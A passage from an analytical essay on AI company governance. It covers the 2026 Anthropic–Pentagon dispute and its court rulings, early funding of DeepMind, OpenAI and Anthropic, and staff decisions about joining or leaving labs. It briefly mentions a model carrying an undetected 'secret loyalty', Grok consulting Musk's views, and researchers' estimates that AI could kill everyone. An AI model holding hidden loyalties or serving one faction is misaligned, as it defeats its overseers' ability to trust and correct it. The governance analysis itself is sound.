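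In the table, "unknown" means that the public evidence is too thin to judge.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several people must agree to any major use | Partly: a Foundation committee can halt releases. Control of internal use unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Doubtful: an unauthorised change reached the public | Unknown inside the companies |
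| Others can remove the leader | On paper, but it failed in 2023 | On paper, but the founders could resist | Yes, through Alphabet | No | No, on the latest known votes | Yes, but in practice the party decides |
| Outsiders can inspect | Partly: narrow, short assessments | Partly: wide access, many redactions | Embedded access unknown | Embedded access unknown | Unknown | State regulators can. Independent access unknown |
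| Rules forbid serving one faction | Partly. Internal models unknown | Yes, on paper. Internal models unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Poor: Grok looked up Musk's views | No: the law protects the party |
| Others have access to the strongest systems | Partly: some models stay internal | Partly: some models stay internal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly, though this may be changing |
| Leaders understand the risks | Partly. Plans for misuse by executives unknown | Partly: rules cover misuse by the company | Partly. Plans for misuse by executives unknown | Little sign of a plan | Little sign of a plan | Little sign of a plan beyond following state rules |
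| Leaders keep costly promises | Mixed: real pauses, but a diluted evaluator pledge | Mixed: lost a contract, but weakened its pause pledge | Weakened its pause pledge. Otherwise unknown | Weakened its pause pledge. Otherwise unknown | Poor: gave up its public benefit status | Z.ai missed its Seoul commitment. Others unknown |
| Leaders leave large decisions open | Partly: the charter's promise is untested | Partly: would slow down only with others | Partly: its head would support a pause | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

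## Should a company be able to refuse its own government?

Backing a country can conflict with backing one of its companies. A company that obeys every order gives its government more power to watch people and use force, but if it refuses, its unelected executives put their judgement above that of an elected government. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US Department of Defense could use Claude, and the government declared the company a risk to national security. People who had backed Anthropic because they wanted the United States to lead then had to decide whether they were backing the company or the country.

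### The two uses in dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a system picks a target and strikes it without a human decision. For a long time the defence department did not object. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

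Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on weapons and surveillance. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and it argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. The objection to weapons is largely a manufacturer's warning about its own product, and it might lapse as the product improves. An AI company has no special authority to make the objection to surveillance, which is a political judgement that the law permits too much. The two objections were not entirely separate, since Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

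### Demand, refusal and penalties

In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, exchanged draft contract language for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

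Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it did not, he would name it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how a company could be both a supply chain risk and essential to national security.

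Amodei refused in public on 26 February. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide what the department wanted. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, and announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

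The formal designations followed on 3 March under two different laws. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties could cost it several billion dollars in revenue that year. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, and said the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, mainly by citing existing laws and policies. After criticism, it added a clause against deliberately using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI had described were "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, which is a reason to discount his opinion somewhat, but he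 had identified a real weakness, because a contract that forbids only what the law already forbids adds little where the law is out of date.

Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful use" a few days earlier, Axios reported. In April The Information reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly included wording against the same two uses but gave Google no right to veto the government's decisions.

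The department could therefore replace Claude fairly easily. By refusing, Anthropic kept Claude out of the two uses, but it could not prevent them.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington over the other. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and that there was no evidence Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The government had also kept discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model with the company, which she thought inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

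In September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The conservative site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority as having no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But the law behind this designation covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law required malicious intent too, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

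| | California court | Washington court |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to give notice first | A serious breach | Harmless |
| Status in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force |

The rulings conflict less than the table suggests. The California case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on all business with contractors, which are much easier to see as punishment than a decision about what the department itself will buy. The courts do disagree about motive. Lin's explanation fits the timing better, because the first mention of a supply chain risk in the record came after the dispute became public. But a customer that has just failed to get the terms it wants also has an ordinary reason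 to leave, which supports the Washington judges' view.

They relied on two pieces of evidence that look weak. One was that Claude had refused some requests from government users. The record in California concerns an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The other was a dispute over a military operation abroad, which press reports identify as the capture of Venezuela's president. The department said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software supplier. Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

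On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and by 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the wider ban remains blocked.

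The September ruling could affect many companies besides Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same power against any American supplier whose restrictions get in the way of its plans. That would seem to include a developer that trains its model to refuse to help anyone seize power, since such training deliberately limits what the model will do. The ruling lets the government's largest department exclude a company for this training, though it doesn't forbid the training itself.

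### The case for letting companies refuse

Once AI does the work of soldiers and officials, its suppliers will be among the few people who can still refuse a government order. If every supplier must accept every order the government calls lawful, there may be nobody left who can refuse.

This matters most for the two uses Anthropic excluded, in which AI would replace the people who read the information the state collects and the people who fire its weapons. "All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive usually decides for itself whether a secret programme is lawful, and a judge may not review it for years, if ever.

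But a company's refusal is a poor substitute for soldiers' refusals. A handful of executives decide for a company, and the government can threaten or tempt all of them at once, which is harder to do with thousands of soldiers who each decide for themselves. Anthropic could not even have enforced its limits, because it could not see what the department asked Claude to do or switch the model off. It had to rely on the department to keep its word.

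Refusal is probably more effective when more people join in. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, opposing a customer their employers wanted to keep. A president can quickly replace one supplier that refuses, but it would be much harder to replace most of the people who know how to build these systems. The penalties therefore matter even to people who think Anthropic was wrong about the contract, because other companies saw how they could be punished for refusing.

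### The case for leaving it to elected governments

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the voters, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. He put it abusively, but many people who dislike him would agree with it. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but they can't remove Amodei. After Anthropic's planned listing, the founders' votes would make it hard for shareholders to remove him either.

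Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic might have meant this as a concession, but no commander should have to call a supplier in the middle of an operation, and a government that agreed to it would be negligent. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to help enforce competition law against itself.

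The argument justifies ending the contract, but not much more. As an article in Lawfare, a magazine on law and national security, points out, nobody disputes that the military may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, so it could have ended the contract quietly. The argument also too quickly equates the president's wishes with the people's. Americans elect Congress too, and a defence secretary who demands more freedom than Congress has considered is not simply carrying out the voters' will.

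The objection gets stronger the further ahead the company is. In February 2026 the department had several suppliers with similar models, so Anthropic's refusal caused it some expense and inconvenience. If one company were a year ahead of its rivals, its refusal could determine whether the country could defend itself. Refusal would then work as a check on the government, but it would also be a veto that no private company should hold. People who want a careful company to gain a large lead are asking for this situation, whether or not they mean to.

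### Should Amodei set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, extends the question of legitimacy beyond military contracts, arguing that Amodei should not be the one to decide how fast frontier AI develops. Unlike refusing a contract, which affects one customer, that decision affects everyone, including people who would gain from faster medical research and people who would rather the technology did not exist.

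The objection holds even if Amodei is sincere and right about the dangers. His company would help set a limit on how fast AI develops while selling the products the limit applies to. Slower development might suit a company that is already near the lead, and outsiders could not easily tell whether he had chosen the pace to protect the public or to increase sales.

Amodei concedes much of this. He accepts that self-regulation is not enough, and when Anderson Cooper asked him on *60 Minutes* in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered "no one". He would presumably add that he has asked for laws and that the Trump administration does not want them. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks he should do nothing until Congress acts, because every company already chooses its own pace, and nobody voted for companies to go as fast as possible either.

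Karpf's point is a stronger argument against giving Amodei authority over others than against letting him slow down his own company. It also applies to Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg, who have no better mandate to speed up than Amodei has to slow down. It applies most strongly to Amodei's plan for companies to coordinate, because a few chief executives who agree on a common speed are governing an industry in private.

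Warning people about AI can weaken a company's claim to independence, because the more dangerous a company says its product is, the odder it seems to leave the decisions to the company. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank close to Trump supported the Pentagon in court by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose.

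### Leaving it to the law

Many people on both sides would rather have Congress settle this. It could specify by law when the government needs a warrant to analyse data about Americans with AI, and when a human must approve the use of force. Such a law would bind OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic, and would still apply under a different president or chief executive. The department's policy on autonomous weapons already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a defence secretary can rewrite it.

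Congress has had chances to limit government surveillance. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it. The two courts had to rely on laws that Congress wrote to keep sabotaged equipment out of government computers. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the Washington judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. He may well be right, but a better reading of that law would still not settle who may use AI to watch whom.

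Law is also slow, and a legislature that rarely challenges the president may pass bad laws or none. Until it acts, the least bad rule is probably that a company may refuse if it states its limits openly before signing, and the government may then buy from someone else but may not punish the company. Each side could decide what to sell or buy, but neither would have the final say on what is right. Under this rule, the department could have dropped Claude in February but could not have ordered its contractors to shun the company.

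If Congress openly authorised one of these uses, the company's position would be weaker. It could still decline to take part, as a conscientious objector may decline to fight, but it would not be justified in trying to stop others.

### Which arrangement protects against whom?

The dangers from companies and from heads of government call for different protections. Requiring companies to obey their government would help against a company acting alone, if it complied. But it would also give the head of government everything the leading company had, and earlier estimates attributed more of the risk of extreme concentration of power to heads of government than to companies.

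A right to refuse helps only if the company wants to use it, so it gives no protection when a president and a chief executive are working together. A president who meets resistance can also turn to a more willing partner, and in 2026 the president easily found one. The only real obstacles to such an alliance are people whose consent both partners need, such as judges who must approve surveillance, legislators who can see how the armed forces use AI, and officers who must personally authorise force.

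The Pentagon already had a sensible safeguard against a company acting alone. It ran fixed copies of Claude that Anthropic could not alter or shut down, and the department and outside cloud providers tested each new version before anyone used it. This prevents a chief executive from changing the model halfway through a war, though the tests could still miss a secret loyalty in the model. Every government that buys AI for its armed forces should insist on something similar.

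The same arrangement left Anthropic unable to see what the military did with Claude, which makes sense if the aim is to limit the company's power but not if it is to limit the president's. Someone independent of both has to be able to check how the military uses it. In the American system, that job belongs mostly to congressional committees and inspectors general, and Trump has dismissed many of the inspectors general.

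## Has backing a trusted AI company worked?

People worried about AI have backed DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in turn. Each time they hoped for a say in how the company developed AI, but their influence shrank once much larger investors arrived. They helped stop Google from being the only company at the frontier. But each new company also joined the race, and by 2023 the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, one of the most committed backers, had concluded that his strategy had failed.

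The last column of the table is a judgement, because nobody can rerun the history.

| Backing | What backers hoped for | What they gave | What they got | Probable result without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010–14 | A careful company with investors who cared about safety | Early capital | Large profits, and an ethics board that met in secret | Much the same |
| OpenAI, from 2015 | A rival to Google that no one person controlled | About $135 million in donations | A strong rival that soon needed commercial investors | Google ahead for longer, in a slower race |
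| OpenAI, 2017 grant | Influence over safety and governance | $30 million | A board seat | OpenAI raises commercial money sooner |
| Anthropic, from 2021 | A more careful company than OpenAI | $124 million in the first round | A somewhat more careful company, now at the front of the race | A similar company with ordinary investors |

### DeepMind and the sale to Google

Tallinn began investing in AI because he thought it was dangerous. He said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He invested early in DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and two partners had started in London in 2010, and joined its board.

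However, DeepMind already had an investor with very different worries. According to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in 1843 magazine, Peter Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million in funding. Thiel had said in 2009 that his biggest fear was that the singularity, the point at which machines outpace human intelligence, would take too long to arrive. Tallinn's fund invested later and ended up with about 1% of the company, so it displaced very little other investment.

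Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, and the early investors made a 5,000% return. The founders had asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale. The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on it and whether it had met. Hassabis said in January 2016 that the board was "progressing very well" but that its discussions were confidential.

The talks about giving DeepMind more independence also failed. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a Wall Street Journal report that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Google had bought DeepMind and was still covering its costs, so it had little reason to give up control.

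A shareholder with 1% could not have blocked the sale, and DeepMind would probably have found the money elsewhere. Tallinn may have encouraged the founders to take safety seriously, but one of them, Shane Legg, was already worried that AI might destroy humanity.

### OpenAI as a counterweight

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a reader's compilation of emails made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's posts.

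Altman's first plan was for a foundation to own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people, including Musk, Bill Gates and Altman, would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The plan was meant to prevent too few people from controlling AI, yet it left these decisions to only five. That is still safer than leaving them to one person, because the five can outvote one another.

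Musk suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment to OpenAI and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. According to OpenAI, he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million (Fortune, 2024). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million.

Greg Brockman, another founder, wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a "neutral group" and make AI about humanity winning rather than any one company winning. But OpenAI was competing for scarce researchers before it had published anything. On the day it launched, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff, and proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

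### Who would control OpenAI?

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they and Musk agreed to create a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk then demanded majority ownership, "absolute control" and the role of chief executive.

His own email was more moderate. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On a board of 16, he expected to have about a quarter of the influence.

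Ilya Sutskever and Brockman did not trust Musk to give up control. They thought he might sincerely intend to, but still keep it once the company came close to AGI. They wrote to him that it would be a mistake to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". In the same email, they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They also admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they were thinking about their own financial returns.

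This was a good analysis of the danger, and the people who raised it had a lot to lose. They avoided giving Musk control of OpenAI, and he left the board in February 2018, but he now controls another AI company, xAI. The events of 2023 showed that they were also right to worry about Altman's position.

OpenAI was still short of money. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher then at Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete seriously with Google in its current form. Brockman, replying to Musk's own worries the same day, called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool and wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

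Musk eventually sued, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. After a three-week trial in 2026, an advisory jury decided in two hours that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Fortune, 2026), so the outcome doesn't vindicate OpenAI's change of structure. The case shows that a donor's claim can expire before a court decides whether it has merit. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

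The founding of OpenAI may have done some good by giving Google a competitor. In a text to Musk in February 2023, which Internal Tech Emails (2026) published, Altman said OpenAI had ensured that neither Google nor anyone else was on course for "unilateral control over AGI". He also doubted that OpenAI would have existed without Musk. Altman was trying to placate an angry former partner, but his first claim is somewhat plausible. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and without OpenAI, Google might have led for years.

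Without OpenAI, Google might have moved more slowly. It had its own chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had been reluctant to offer them to the public. ChatGPT's success made Google hurry and attracted a lot of investment to AI. People who backed OpenAI because they feared a Google monopoly got much of what they wanted, but their support did not prevent the race that some of them had also hoped to avoid.

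### The $30 million board seat

Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant to OpenAI was mainly an attempt to buy influence. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems.

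Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a company building it would probably have far more influence than an organisation that only studied the risks. That forecast has held up well. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it was no longer aware of any clear disagreements with OpenAI but expected that some might appear.

Open Philanthropy disclosed its close ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing these ties helps readers judge the decision, but it doesn't make the advice independent.

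For a while the seat gave Karnofsky real influence. After Musk left, he was one of four directors, according to OpenAI. The court exhibits also suggest that he resisted the turn towards profit. In September 2017, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis reported Altman as saying that the plan had "irked" Karnofsky, and that he might give more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. This account is second-hand, and nobody had committed the money. OpenAI created its for-profit arm anyway, and Microsoft's first investment was more than 30 times the size of the grant.

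Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year and later voted to dismiss Altman.

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for the grant, puts the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". He thinks OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created the for-profit arm sooner, because it would have run short of cash earlier. Other donors might also have given more.

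He was defending his own money, but the timing supports him, since OpenAI was more than a year old when the grant arrived. Some people objected that luck matters a lot in AI research, and that $30 million would have paid for more attempts at the breakthroughs that later impressed investors. That is possible, but the grant was only about a fifth of OpenAI's donations, and Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that there was a "very large appetite" to invest. So the grant probably made little difference to OpenAI's survival. Its effect on safety is harder to judge, because a director can persuade colleagues in private without leaving much evidence.

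### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI promised in its April 2018 charter that if a careful rival neared AGI, it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead. It planned to work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. If every company made and kept such a promise, the leader would no longer need to hurry.

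The weakness of OpenAI's charter is that OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful enough, shares its values and is close enough to AGI. OpenAI's executives and investors would all lose if it decided that a rival met these conditions. In late 2026, Anthropic led the public benchmarks and did slightly better than OpenAI on published evidence of safety, but OpenAI competed with it as hard as before. OpenAI could say that Anthropic is not close enough to AGI or not careful enough, and the charter gives nobody else the power to overrule it.

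OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when four directors, including Sutskever and Toner, dismissed Altman because they thought he had not been consistently candid with them. According to Sutskever's later testimony in Musk's lawsuit, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company, but no merger followed.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him, which made the employees' threat to leave credible. Altman returned to OpenAI under a new board, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. A law firm's review later found that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that his conduct had not required them to dismiss him.

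Whoever was right about Altman, this was the clearest test of what earlier backers had paid for, which was a non-profit board that could overrule the company's commercial interests. The board tried to do so, but if the directors had held firm, most of the staff might have gone to Microsoft and built the same systems there, leaving the non-profit in control of an almost empty company.

### The founding of Anthropic

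Amodei and several colleagues had already left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. People familiar with the founders' thinking told Semafor that the group did not believe OpenAI was focused enough on safety. Tallinn was glad to see a company that focused on safety and led its first round of investment, but he was uneasy about it. He said that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead of taking one himself.

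Two years later, Tallinn was disappointed that Anthropic and other companies he had funded did not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was far more careful than its rivals, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be doing such work.

Some early investors also seem to have believed that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier forward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined the company in November 2025, finds at least some evidence of this in a footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He says that if Anthropic broke such a promise, that would be a reason to trust its other promises less. He adds that the company did give something up by holding back, and that abandoning a sincere intention is different from breaking a promise.

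Anthropic showed real caution in 2022, when it had a version of Claude ready and chose not to release it before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But although a promise to stay behind the frontier is morally different from an intention to do so, the difference is little help to an investor who wanted to fund a company that stayed behind and now owns part of one that leads.

Anthropic would probably have found money without these backers. Other former OpenAI researchers have raised large sums from ordinary venture capitalists, and Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic by 2023. Semafor reported that even Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was an early investor. Sympathetic backers may have spared the founders some commercial pressure at the start and reassured their first recruits, but the company soon needed much more money than those backers had.

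Carlsmith feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he is less confident than he would like to be that the world is better off with the company in it. He points out that the comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. Some would be at non-profits or in government, and others might have stayed at OpenAI, where more allies might have helped the board in November 2023.

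### How is a race to the top supposed to work?

Anthropic's answer to the charge of proliferation is that it improves its rivals. Amodei calls this the race to the top, and stresses that it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In Amodei's account, a practice spreads in four steps:

1. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, which he calls X.
2. Some people choose to work there because of X.
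3. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason.
4. After a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in X.

Amodei says this happens "almost without fail", and that customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure. Rivals can also copy published safety research directly. Amodei can see who accepts his job offers and why, but outsiders can't, and a claim about an unnamed X is hard to check.

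Zvi Mowshowitz replied in December 2026 that the effect was "cool" but might give a false signal, because applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about X even if they don't. Other companies may then overestimate how much X matters to recruits. The practice would still spread, but rivals could drop it once they noticed the mistake.

### Which practices have spread?

Published safety frameworks are the best example in Amodei's favour. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But others also pushed companies to publish frameworks. The evaluators now called METR had helped to develop the idea and were promoting it to other companies, and the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16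 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. Anthropic probably made this easier by showing that a frontier company could publish one.

Safeguards against biological weapons are a better test because they burden companies more. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did something similar with ChatGPT agent two months later. OpenAI may have been following its own framework, which required such measures once its models became capable enough. Even then, that framework existed partly because of Anthropic's example, and it led to a real precaution.

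The promise of embedded evaluators spread even faster. Altman matched Amodei's pledge within days, too soon for recruits to have exerted much pressure, so public alarm about that summer's incidents is a more likely explanation. But thezvi points out that both companies have given evaluators less access than they promised.

Companies have a worse record on promises that could make them lose their place at the frontier. In 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. So competitors can also converge on weaker standards. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but disbanded the team less than a year later. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's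 use of Claude, other companies took the work on terms the Pentagon preferred.

One would expect roughly this if rivals copy practices that are cheap or that they would soon have needed anyway. Carlsmith, who thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, is wary of arguments that depend on the company doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

Public exposure has sometimes changed how companies behave even when no other company had set a good example. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agreements that barred some former employees from criticising the company or disclosing that the agreements existed. Both companies stopped enforcing the agreements in 2024, after they became public.

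Anthropic's record on regulation is also mixed. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi complains that the company used its preference for narrow, careful rules to argue against SB 1047, a California safety bill he considered already narrow and careful. After lawmakers amended the bill in 2024, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. The following year, Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, which California adopted. A company that wants its rivals to behave better has a strong reason to support binding rules, since these apply to rivals regardless of where recruits choose to work.

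### Is the top high enough?

A leading company also speeds up the field, as Amodei admits, so thezvi concludes that Anthropic is leading its rivals in a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices. He considers this a bad trade-off because Anthropic's own standards, the "top" in its theory, are still "woefully inadequate".

The central question in the dispute is whether Anthropic's methods would be enough to control superintelligence. If they would, persuading every other company to adopt them could justify a faster race. If not, companies that all adopted them would still be building superintelligence they could not control, and would build it sooner.

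Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, thinks the methods are not enough yet. He wrote in September 2026 that the company was "trying its best" but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. That number is a personal guess, and many researchers would give a much lower one. But his view that the company has no plan deserves weight, because he knows the work well and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

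Researchers may still find better methods, which other companies could then adopt. Amodei thinks that safe AI is possible and that the right choices can make the risks very small. But the race to the top shows only how good practices might spread, and gives no reason to think researchers will discover good enough ones in time.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution. He thought he was unusually well suited to the work and that it might matter in ways nobody had foreseen. He also wanted to test his ideas about alignment against the practical engineering.

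He concedes an unusual amount in his post. He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more and thinks Anthropic might play an important part in that. He writes that no company has an adequate plan, and that the best one he knows of amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem in time. He also says that in a wiser world, nobody would allow Anthropic or its competitors to build superintelligence yet. One reader said the post fully justified not taking the job.

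He answers several objections:

- *The constitution may not matter much.* Most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions. He largely accepts this, but thinks that badly chosen instructions could also be dangerous, and could affect whether people can misuse AI to seize power.
- *Anthropic may do more harm than good.* He doubts it, but doesn't think the answer settles the matter, because someone can do useful work inside a harmful organisation.
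- *Slowing AI is more important, and easier to pursue from outside.* He supports slowing it, but thinks that someone also has to use the extra time to make AI safe. A company can help with slowing too, by sharing credible evidence of danger.
- *Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI.* He considers this a real cost and accepts it.
- *A job there could stop him speaking freely or change his views.* Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work for it, but he can otherwise publish his own opinions. He sees some remaining risk from social pressure and from owning shares.

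Carlsmith's answer about shares is the least satisfying. A commenter on his post asked why he would take equity at all when his job might include saying that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith plans to arrange his finances so that he could afford for the shares to lose their value. That would make it easier to give an unwelcome opinion, but he may still prefer to avoid the loss.

### Coxon's reasons for leaving

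Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to The Next Web, he thought their safety work was too weak for the pressure these companies face, though he did not claim it was fake. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he urged other employees to reconsider their work.

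He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. This makes his sincerity hard to doubt, but he could still be wrong about the risk. His post had more than 150 million views within two days. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that such warnings leave people anxious and unsure what to do. Amodei published his essay on pacing four days after the resignation, but there is no evidence that the resignation prompted it.

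Sharma and Monalisa argue in The Indian Express that the public should not have to depend on employees speaking out to learn what happens inside AI companies. They are right, but until outside inspection is much better, current and former employees will remain one of the best sources.

Coxon and Carlsmith made different decisions, but both think the danger is serious, and neither thinks private companies should be free to impose it on everyone. Coxon worked on pretraining, and improving that makes models more capable, while Carlsmith worked on the constitution, and improving that might make them safer. Someone could therefore consistently think that Coxon was right to leave and Carlsmith was right to join.

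### Would someone worse take the job?

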